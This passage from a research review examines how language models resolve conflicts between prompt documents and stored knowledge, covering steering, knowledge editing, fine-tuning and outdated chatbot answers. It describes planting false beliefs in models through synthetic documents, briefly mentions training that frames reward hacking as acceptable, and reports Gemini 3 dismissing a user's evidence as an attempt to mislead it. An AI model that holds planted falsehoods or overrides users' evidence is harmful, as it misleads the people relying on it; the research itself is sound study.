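In the simplest condition, the prompt contained one sentence stating a wrong answer, followed by the question. In a second condition, the model first answered without a document. Its answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message said that a new source gave a different answer. In a third condition, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer from the prompt.

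| Model | Sentence alone, popular | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, popular | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

With the sentence alone, the subject's popularity made little difference except in Llama. Once the models had stated their own answers, all except Gemini resisted the document clearly more often on popular subjects. Across the five models, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views (about 2.7 times as many views, if the logarithm is natural) reduced the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. DeepSeek's low figures are partly due to replies that gave neither answer, about a quarter of the total in this condition.

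The effect of popularity may partly reflect whether a model could answer correctly without a document. The models did so on only 40% to 62% of the questions, and it is reasonable to abandon a poor guess about an obscure film. When the prompt repeated the model's original answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. Stating an answer first may also make a model more likely to keep it, however weak the underlying knowledge.

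The instruction had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the document every time. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini rarely followed it when told to use their own knowledge, so they still had access to their stored answers.

How often a fact changes may also matter. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict resistance. But *DYNAMICQA*, whose questions include changing facts, had earlier found that changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. The popularity effect for film directors may therefore not hold for questions about current officeholders.

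### Plausible documents and mixed evidence

On 60 questions, Llama did not give the answer in the single false sentence. Its original answer had been right in most of these cases, and a few of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Rejecting absurd claims is sensible, but it offers little protection against a document that names last year's officeholder, because outdated claims usually look plausible.

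Models also tend to follow the prompt more often when it contains more evidence against their memory. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues in which models gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time when they received 50 to 100 passages. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) increased the amount of contradicting context eightfold. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched the context rose from 49% to 74%, while the share that matched its memory fell from 34% to 17%.

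When some documents support the answer stored in a model's parameters and others contradict it, the model may give the stored answer. Özer and Yıldız cite earlier work that found this especially in larger models, possibly because they have learned more facts and so more often have a stored answer to give. If that answer is outdated, a single old article among the search results might be enough for the model to keep giving it. The model may also have learned only one side of a disagreement. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that, without documents, the best of 32 models recalled both conflicting accounts on only 52.4% of questions.

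Other evidence suggests that models do not reliably fall back on correct knowledge when the prompt contains errors. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a text and a list of facts from a database. GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 90 on 802 simple questions when both sources supported the correct answer. Its score was 47 when the database facts were wrong and 68 when the text was wrong.

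The correct answers were real-world facts, so if a model had consistently used accurate memory to settle these disagreements, its score should have fallen less. Larger models were not clearly more resistant either. With wrong database facts, Llama-3.1-70B scored 47 and the 8B version 37, but with wrong text both scored 63. Zhao and colleagues tested conflicts between two supplied sources and did not measure what the models already knew, so the results are only indirect evidence about memory.

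### How the two answers compete inside the model

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and the readout turns the final total into scores for possible answers. Jin and colleagues (2024) identified attention heads that mainly carry recalled facts and others that mainly carry information from the prompt. Jeripity Venkata notes that the heads differ in their dominant function, so one head can do some of both.

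For example, suppose a passage states that the capital of France is Lyon. The recall heads might add 5 points to the score for "Paris" while the copying heads add 4 to "Lyon", so the model answers "Paris". If the passage repeats the claim and the copying heads add 6, the model answers "Lyon". Weakening the recall heads enough would have the same effect. This simple sum leaves out interactions between layers, but it shows how the answer can depend on both how strong the stored belief is and how often the passage repeats the claim.

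Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues (2025) traced errors in document-based answers to copying heads that failed to retain the document's content and to feedforward layers that added too much stored knowledge.

Interventions on attention heads can make a model favor its memory or the passage more often. Lou and colleagues compared several such methods on Gemma-2-9B, using questions with substituted answers. When used to favor the model's parametric knowledge, PH3 raised the share of answers that matched it from 33% to 62%, and JUICE raised it to 78%. When used to favor the passage, PH3 raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 53% to 54%, and JUICE raised it to 67%.

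### A steering direction between memory and context

Lou and colleagues' own method needs no search for individual heads. Like Hossain and colleagues' date edit, it shifts the activations along one direction. To calculate that direction, they average the activations at the last token of the prompt for questions with and without a contradicting passage, then subtract the average with the passage from the average without it. They use only questions that the model answers correctly without the passage, including in four rewordings, and incorrectly with it. They apply the shift at the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions. Adding a multiple of the direction makes the model favour parametric knowledge, and subtracting one makes it favour the passage. The table gives results on new questions from the same test.

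| Model | Matched parametric knowledge, before and after steering towards it | Matched the passage, before and after steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% → 57% | 49% → 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 55% | 37% → 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% → 81% | 53% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% → 59% | 46% → 60% |

The direction partly reflects whether any passage is present. It still worked, though less well, when Lou and colleagues calculated it from passages that agreed with the stored answer or from irrelevant ones. On one set of questions, steering towards stored answers with the original direction raised their share of responses from 16% to 87%. The direction calculated from agreeing passages raised it to 73%, and the one from irrelevant passages to 74%. This fits a report by Sitao Cheng and colleagues (2024) that models did not use their stored answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt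 contained context, even if it was irrelevant.

Lou and colleagues also tested the direction on tasks closer to real use. On a retrieval test with deliberately false documents, steering towards the prompt raised Llama's score from 62% to 82%. The score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8% on another test, where documents could be long, stale or only partly relevant. Steering can't supply an answer that the documents lack, and it can't help the model much in finding the right sentence.

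Steering towards the prompt reduced accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions the models had answered perfectly without a contradicting passage, accuracy fell to between 86% and 92%. The method also doesn't determine which source is right, so a model steered towards its documents would probably accept more false claims as well as more genuine updates.

### Outdated documents in the store

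A document store can become outdated just as a model can. If a company's database still contains last year's price list, a model that follows its documents will quote the wrong price. Training the model to rely more on retrieved text would make this error more common.

ERASE, which Belinda Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits stored knowledge as new information arrives. Özer and Yıldız, who built Unified Clark from the news articles collected for ERASE, tested another remedy that keeps old facts but attaches dates to them. A language model turns the question into a subject, a relation, an object and a date, then extracts the relevant facts from the documents in the same form and stores them. It answers using only the entries that match the question. For example, two entries for the same company might name one chief executive in 2019 and her successor in 2023, so the model can answer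 questions about either year.

On Unified Clark, four models using this method answered 69% to 76% of questions correctly. With ordinary retrieval, which selected the 12 most relevant excerpts, they answered 39% to 68% correctly. The three models that could process all the articles at once answered only 39% to 47% correctly when given them. On Temporal Wiki, models using the method kept 90% to 92% of their previously correct answers and corrected 81% to 83% of the others. Both rates were higher than when models received the whole page.

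These gains required extra processing for each set of documents, and the method depends on reliable dates. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models that graded the answers, was also one of the models tested. The improvement is still large, and the weaker results with whole documents suggest that a mix of old and new facts can lead a model to wrong answers even when it is told to ignore its parametric knowledge.

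### Evidence that made conflict forecasts worse

A document can change a model's answer without improving it. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) found this in forecasts of armed conflict. For 660 cases from 22 countries, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o predicted whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. The models first received only the country and the period, then also the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months.

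Nemkova scored the forecasts with a form of F1 suited to yes-or-no predictions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of predicted escalations that happened, and recall is the share of actual escalations that the model predicted. With the event counts, F1 fell from 0.37 to 0.25 for Llama and from 0.33 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. Predicting escalation every time would have scored 0.33.

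Part of this fall is less bad than it looks, because Llama had predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per conflict event. With the counts, it predicted escalation less often, so its recall there fell from 100% to 40%, but its precision rose from 25% to 30%. The harm is clearer in countries with moderate coverage, where Llama's precision fell from 26% to 19% and GPT-4o's from 28% to 16%. Violence escalated in 22% of those cases, so random guesses would have been more precise than either model.

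Nemkova suggests that the models did not know what level of violence was normal for each country. A count of 200 events could mean something quite different in Myanmar than in South Sudan. A logistic regression without country names scored 0.40, which shows that the task was partly predictable. But the regression used deaths as well as events and covered a more recent period, so the language models might not have been able to do as well with the older, simpler counts they received.

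### Graders that overrule the reference answer

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers against a reference supplied in the prompt. The grader only has to compare the two, so its own answer to the question should not affect the grade. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by replacing the reference with a different answer.

Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. After the swap, the grader should accept the second and reject the first. A grader that had memorized the original answer and ignored the reference would do the opposite and score 0%, while random grading would score about 50%. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap on SciQ, a set of science questions, and FreshQA, which includes facts that change. Random replacements were of the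 same type as the original answer, such as another person, but could be absurd. GPT-5 wrote the plausible replacements.

| Grader | SciQ, random | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% → 36% | 97% → 70% | 99% → 97% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 50% | 97% → 64% | 98% → 90% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 99% → 49% | 98% → 70% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99% → 85% | 98% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
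| GPT-5 | 98% → 95% | 98% → 95% | 100% → 100% |

The most severe errors occurred when graders rejected candidate answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy barely changed when the replacement reference was the grader's own mistaken answer to the question. The graders could therefore follow the procedure, and most failures came from the conflict with their parametric knowledge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples and giving more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any test, so the weakness isn't inevitable, although Lee and colleagues describe it as general.

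These results seem to contradict Jeripity Venkata's, in which models nearly always accepted a single false sentence. The form of the task may explain the difference. A grader has to decide whether an answer is correct, which may lead it to use its own knowledge, and the reference answer comes with no supporting text. Many of the random replacements were also far less plausible than the claims in a typical retrieved document.

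This weakness can distort tests of whether a model is up to date. If a grader learned the name of an old officeholder, it may reject a correct answer that names the new one, even when the benchmark's reference also names the new one. Real updates resemble the plausible replacements, so this error should be less common than the SciQ results suggest, but GPT-4o still lost eight points on plausible replacements in FreshQA. FutureBench also used a model, Gemini 3 Flash, as its grader. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 grades, but no person checked the answers, and both models could have learned the same outdated information.

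## Is new information absorbed better from the prompt or from retraining?

Tests of knowledge conflicts usually count an update as successful if the model repeats the new answer. This is a weak test because changing one fact also changes the answers to other questions. For example, after a country gets a new leader, a model could repeat the new leader's name and still answer "Where was the country's leader born?" incorrectly.

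Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built a test from such questions. One of them asks who is married to the British prime minister, which requires two facts:

1. The head of government of the United Kingdom is Boris Johnson.
2. Boris Johnson's spouse is Carrie Johnson.

The update replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak in the first fact. The model then has to combine this with a fact it should already have, that Sunak is married to Akshata Murty. Researchers call questions that link two or more facts multi-hop questions.

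### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. The ROME method changes one feedforward layer. MEMIT extends it to several layers and many facts, and MEND trains a second network to calculate the changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-J. They found real changes by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023, and built 1,868 test items around new officeholders. They kept only items where GPT-J could recall the other facts the answer depended on. Each item had three phrasings, and GPT-J passed an item if it answered any of them correctly.

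| Method | Repeated the new fact | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update, original answers | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| MeLLo | – | – | 85.9% |

After GPT-J was edited with ROME or MEMIT, it repeated every new fact but answered almost none of the questions that depended on one, such as who a country's new leader is married to. It did better when it wrote out its reasoning steps, probably because the new leader's name was then in the text and the model could use it to recall the spouse.

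Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the new facts in a searchable list. The model splits the question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. It then retrieves the closest fact from the list and revises the draft if the two disagree. GPT-J did much better with MeLLo than it had on the original questions without any update. Splitting up the question must therefore account for part of the gain, so the table does not isolate the effect of putting new facts in the prompt instead of the weights.

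A second set of questions used invented changes, such as making James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E. With MEMIT, GPT-J repeated 96.2% of these changes, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 40.5% to 7.0%. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) argues that such edits cause unrealistic failures because they conflict with related facts and common sense. Those conflicts can't be the main explanation here, because MEMIT did even worse with real changes.

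Newer editing methods do better on multi-hop questions. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports multi-hop accuracy of 59% for its method on GPT-J. On GPT-2 Large, the method reached 50%, against 35% for an earlier one, although it sometimes recalled the edited fact itself less reliably. Editing weights therefore does not inevitably lead to poor multi-hop performance.

### Ripple effects on neighbouring facts

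An update should change some related facts and leave others alone. When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence changed, but who his mother is stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested both requirements. It checked whether the update carried over to logical consequences, two kinds of two-step question, and other names for the same person. It also checked whether adding an item to a list, such as another sibling, displaced the existing ones, and whether other facts about the subject stayed the same.

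They compared weight editing with adding one sentence to the prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. They scored only updates the model could repeat and questions it had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows two of the checks for a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, using invented changes.

| Check | Random subjects, ROME | Random subjects, prompt | Popular subjects, ROME | Popular subjects, prompt |
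|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences changed correctly | 54% | 71% | 22% | 57% |
| Other facts about the subject survived | 39% | 70% | 21% | 78% |

After a ROME edit about a popular subject, LLaMA correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions about other facts that it had answered correctly before the edit (second row). Logical consequences were also harder to update for popular subjects, possibly because the model had learned more related facts about them. This is a concern for facts about national leaders, who are usually well known.

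On average across all the checks, LLaMA scored 29 percentage points higher with the fact in its prompt than after a ROME edit, and GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, scored more than 10 points higher. But on one kind of two-step question about recent facts, GPT-NeoX scored 54% after a ROME edit and 29% with the fact in its prompt.

The two methods also failed differently. When LLaMA had the fact in its prompt, 71% of a sample of 200 errors were replies such as "unknown" and 11% were the old answer. With ROME, those shares were 45% and about 21%. The words "Imagine that" present the fact as hypothetical, which may have made the model less willing to answer. Still, "unknown" is less likely to mislead a user than an outdated name.

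### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Editing methods insert isolated statements, but ordinary fine-tuning can use whole documents, so it can be compared more directly with the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its prompt or as training data.

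In one test, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, such as the director of a certain film. The model was then given a description and had to choose the matching name from four options. With the whole training set in its prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred other celebrities' names that had followed a description in training. Its low accuracy therefore reflects a learned bias towards those names as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

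The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in a richer test. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, the correct conclusion is that gruds are rony. The prompt still gave better results overall, but fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other statements in the articles supported the same conclusion. When the articles contained only one fact about a category, the prompt hardly helped.

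The advantage of the prompt also depended on the model. On some questions, including these chains of reasoning, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Long prompts also caused interference, so Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from the largest data sets in the prompt.

They then used the prompt to improve the training data. A model with the documents in its prompt wrote rephrasings of them and conclusions drawn from them, which they added to the fine-tuning set. For instance, "femp are more dangerous than glon" yields "glon are less dangerous than femp". Fine-tuning on this larger set narrowed or closed the gap with prompting, and in many cases worked better than prompting. The original documents had implied the reversed statements, but training had never required the model to produce them.

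In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) reached a similar result with more realistic material. They wrote 75 hypothetical news items in mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions on each. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another announced that a runner called Andres Patel had broken the 100-metre record, so the model had to stop naming Usain Bolt as the record holder.

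Among six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the two smallest struggled even with the news in the prompt. Those with at least 3 billion weights did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news item alone, even though the training data introduced it in several different ways.

Park and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training data, all written by the model: paraphrases, implications, and questions with answers. To produce the questions and answers, the model first wrote questions about the news, then answered them in a separate conversation with the news in its prompt. The training examples contained the questions and answers but not the news. With 1,024 of these conversations per news item, the larger models came close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt in mathematics and coding. A gap remained in the other subjects, including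 records and events, which are most like superseded facts.

The format of the training examples mattered a great deal. When Park and colleagues put the news before each question and answer, the models learned almost nothing they could use later when the news was absent. This is probably because the news already made the answer easy to predict, so training had little error to correct. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that splitting the expanded documents into single sentences improved learning. A company that fine-tunes a model on complete reports, which state each new fact at the start and apply it later, might therefore benefit less than it expects.

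Other comparisons give a more mixed picture:

- *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning did better on strings like those in training, and the two methods did equally well on unfamiliar ones.
- *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) found that training on plain text barely improved multi-hop accuracy, while training on questions and answers gave the highest accuracy overall. Some of that gain may come from practice with the type of question.
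- *PASTA* (2026) trained a model on paraphrases and self-generated material about news articles, and raised its accuracy on the new facts from 2% to as much as 82%.

Most of these experiments add new facts, so they don't show how well prompting or retraining overrides old ones. For example, Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense articles, so the model had no earlier answer to replace.

### Why a model can recall a fact it can't use

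*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) followed models during fine-tuning and found that they could repeat a new fact long before they could use it to answer other questions. Their accuracy on those questions also stayed lower than their accuracy in repeating the fact. The paper proposes that fine-tuning stores the fact where the model's existing reasoning doesn't use it.

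The prime minister example shows how this might happen. The model needs Sunak's name early enough for later layers to look up whom he married. If the name becomes available only in the last few layers, the model can still state it but has no layers left for the lookup. The study found that copying activations within the model could make a stored fact usable, which supports this account. It also proposes a training method that brings the representations in the relevant layers closer together.

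Another remedy is to make the model use the new fact during training. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embedded each update in a story and trained models on questions that required the new fact as an intermediate step. This substantially improved multi-hop reasoning in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B without reducing accuracy on the facts themselves.

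### How firmly models hold inserted facts

A user may challenge an updated answer, or the model may reconsider it while reasoning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether inserted facts withstand this. They used 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and compared three ways of inserting them into Llama 3.3 70B:

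- The prompt method used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts.
- The editing method changed selected weights to insert a series of short statements.
- The document method fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The first test was whether the claim affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually did with both the prompt and the documents, except when the claim was among the most absurd. The editing method performed poorly.

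Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would give up a false claim when challenged. In one test, they told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claim and sometimes argued back, while models given it in the prompt often gave it up. Qwen3-32B, trained on documents in the same way, also kept its false claims about equally often at every length of reasoning tested, up to 1,200 tokens.

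The prompted models were right to give up false claims, and the instruction to rely on common sense directly contradicted their system prompt. For genuine updates, however, the result suggests that a user who insists on the old answer may persuade a model to abandon a correct fact in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two approaches by training models to treat facts listed in the system prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the claims still held up less well under push-back than those inserted through documents.

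The document method worked less well for implausible facts. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from inserted false ones using a model's activations. The classifiers detected most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. Real updates are usually plausible, so they should be among the easier facts to insert.

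The method may work less well for general attitudes than for facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. This training was meant to stop a model that learns reward hacking from becoming harmful in other ways, but it failed to do so.

Training facts firmly into a model also has a drawback that these tests don't measure. A leader's name learned from thousands of documents will eventually become outdated. If the model keeps producing that name as persistently as it produced the false claims, a later correction in the prompt may have less effect.

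### The costs of each method

Information in a prompt lasts only for the session and takes up space, and the model may ignore it. An external list of facts saves space, but retrieval gets harder as the list grows. With all 1,868 of Zhong and colleagues' real changes in the list, accuracy with MeLLo fell from 86% to 31% for GPT-J, but only from 91% to 86% for GPT-3.5, a more capable model. Accuracy was lower still when MEND put all the changes into GPT-J's weights, falling from 38% to 5%. A list is also easier to maintain than weights, because an operator can delete an entry when the fact changes again.

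Changes to the weights persist and need no space in the prompt, but they can have side effects. Without precautions, the model trained by Slocum and colleagues tended to mention the inserted claim in unrelated answers, so they mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and added a marker to each synthetic document. In most of Park and colleagues' training runs, the model at some point got worse at answering questions with the news in the prompt, even as it got better at answering without it. Longer training often reversed the decline.

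Continued training on newer text doesn't have to damage older knowledge. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, five of the six models improved on questions about events before their cutoffs. Occasional continued training may suit a large body of new material, but facts that change every few months are better kept in a prompt or an external list.

### Updating a model while it is in use

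Test-time training falls between prompting and retraining. The model changes some of its weights, or a compact memory, as it processes new text. In principle, it could absorb new information without keeping the original document in the prompt.

The results so far are modest. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, point out that next-token training doesn't explicitly require a model to keep a fact accessible after many later changes to its memory. They therefore added training questions that came long after the relevant event, with unrelated events in between. On BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, this raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points in one model and 1.3 in another. On a test of finding one fact in a long text, the gains were 1.5 and 3.3 points. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the delay and how much from practice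 at answering questions.

The timing of updates also matters. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared 24 schedules with the same number of updates in a model with 760 million weights, and accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%. An update count can mislead partly because one system may need one update to answer a question and another may need two. Zhao and colleagues recommend separate scores for learning a fact, remembering it later and leaving unrelated behaviour unchanged.

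These findings are only indirect evidence about how models handle facts that have changed. A memory that retains everything could keep the names of both the old leader and the new one, so better retention might make the model more likely to revert to the old answer. A direct test would supply the old fact, then the new one, then a long stretch of unrelated text, and count how often the model still gave the old answer or used it to answer a multi-hop question.

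## Why do deployed assistants with web search still give outdated answers?

Most popular chatbots can now search the web, so they should be able to report events after their knowledge cutoffs without any change to their weights. To give a current answer, an assistant has to:

1. notice that the answer may depend on recent events,
2. run a search,
3. find a current source,
4. accept what the source reports, even if it contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, and
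5. use it correctly in the answer.

An outdated answer looks the same to the user whichever step failed, but the fix depends on the step. For example, a better search engine doesn't help if the assistant never searches.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied that the United States had invaded. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims of his capture probably came from misinformation.

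Wired called such errors expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, instead blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. When it put Wired's question to ChatGPT on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

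Searches cost money and slow down replies, so automated systems decide which questions need one. OpenAI says in its marketing that whether ChatGPT searches depends on the question, but according to CJR, AI companies do not disclose how these decisions are made. After Perplexity answered a question about an event incorrectly, its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and had therefore used fewer computing resources to answer it. If so, the error came from the search step and was unrelated to how recent the event was.

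In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed the language models themselves. He argued that they are tied to their training date and lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise, while companies fix individual errors as they appear. When he ran a brief test a few hours after Wired's, ChatGPT no longer made the mistake, and he inferred that OpenAI had already patched it.

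A patch would also explain the Tow Center's correct answer two days later, so its retest is weak evidence that the chatbot searches inconsistently. The extra news coverage by January 5 may also have made a search more likely. Separating these explanations would have required asking the question many times in the first few hours and recording whether each reply involved a search. Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the error. Both rely on language models with knowledge cutoffs, so a cutoff alone doesn't guarantee such an error.

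Searching the web on every question would only partly solve the problem. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. Irrelevant results worsened this second problem, which also grew over the course of a conversation.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18, 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). When he told it the year was 2025, it repeatedly dismissed his evidence and suggested he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pretraining data ended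 in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

Gemini could not search at first, so its error was rejecting the evidence that Karpathy supplied. Some caution about a user's claims is reasonable, but a model's weights contain no information about how much time has passed since training.

A similar error occurred when the date came from the system prompt instead of a user. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model's summarised reasoning described that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction. Users have also reported that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning labelled genuine search results as satire or a simulation, although its final answers were usually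 reasonable.

The problem predates Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told the model that the date was April 3, 2025. The model replied that its "internal system clock" showed April 3, 2024, although language models have no such clock. Another user explained that models in the Gemini app can look up the date, but those in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, can't because they have no tools by default.

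People shared these anecdotes because they were strange, so they don't show how often the error occurs. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem more systematically. It measured the current year both by asking the model directly and by checking which verb tense the model predicted after a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If "was" is more likely than "is" or "will", the model treats 1960 as past. The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future forms become more likely than past ones. In 13 base models, the implied year was on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data.

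van Adrichem and colleagues then put a different current year in the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model, which they had trained with a date in its system prompt, named the new year correctly 94.6% of the time. But the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. The best result for verbs was 53%, from Qwen3.5-27B, which named the year correctly every time.

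Most of these years were far from the present, so the test is harder than one in which only a year or two has passed. The study did not include Gemini 3, and predicting a verb is different from judging whether a news report is real. Still, the study shows that a model can repeat the date in its prompt while other parts of its behaviour reflect an older one. This could explain why Gemini still treated recent events as fictional after being given the date.

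### Where answers about same-day news go wrong

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. A language model wrote the questions from BBC articles published the same day, in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

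Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into types. The last column of the table matches these types to the steps in a correct answer.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved little or nothing relevant | 38.8% | Searching or finding a source |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% | Finding a source |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% | Accepting the source |
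| Misread the source, named the wrong person or place, or dropped a qualifier | 9.3% | Using the source |
| Gave a malformed answer | 9.2% | Using the source |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% | Unclear |

Over 70% of the errors therefore arose before the model had a suitable source. The shares are uncertain, because all three graders agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues also suspect that the share of errors attributed to confused dates is too low, since many of the wrong sources reported on a different period.

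The test can't measure how often chatbots fail to notice that a question concerns recent events. Its questions included the current date, as in "Today is February 10, 2026", which made the need for a search much clearer than it is in ordinary use. Failures like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture may therefore be more common than these results suggest.

Overriding the evidence accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. That fits the reports of Gemini 3 doubting genuine news, but these errors made up only about 1.3% of its answers. The category also includes errors unrelated to outdated beliefs, such as converting a figure from miles to kilometres.

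With search off, accuracy on questions about the United States and Canada fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, so the models could often infer an answer from older knowledge. The options also helped when search was on. On one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the models had to write their own answers.

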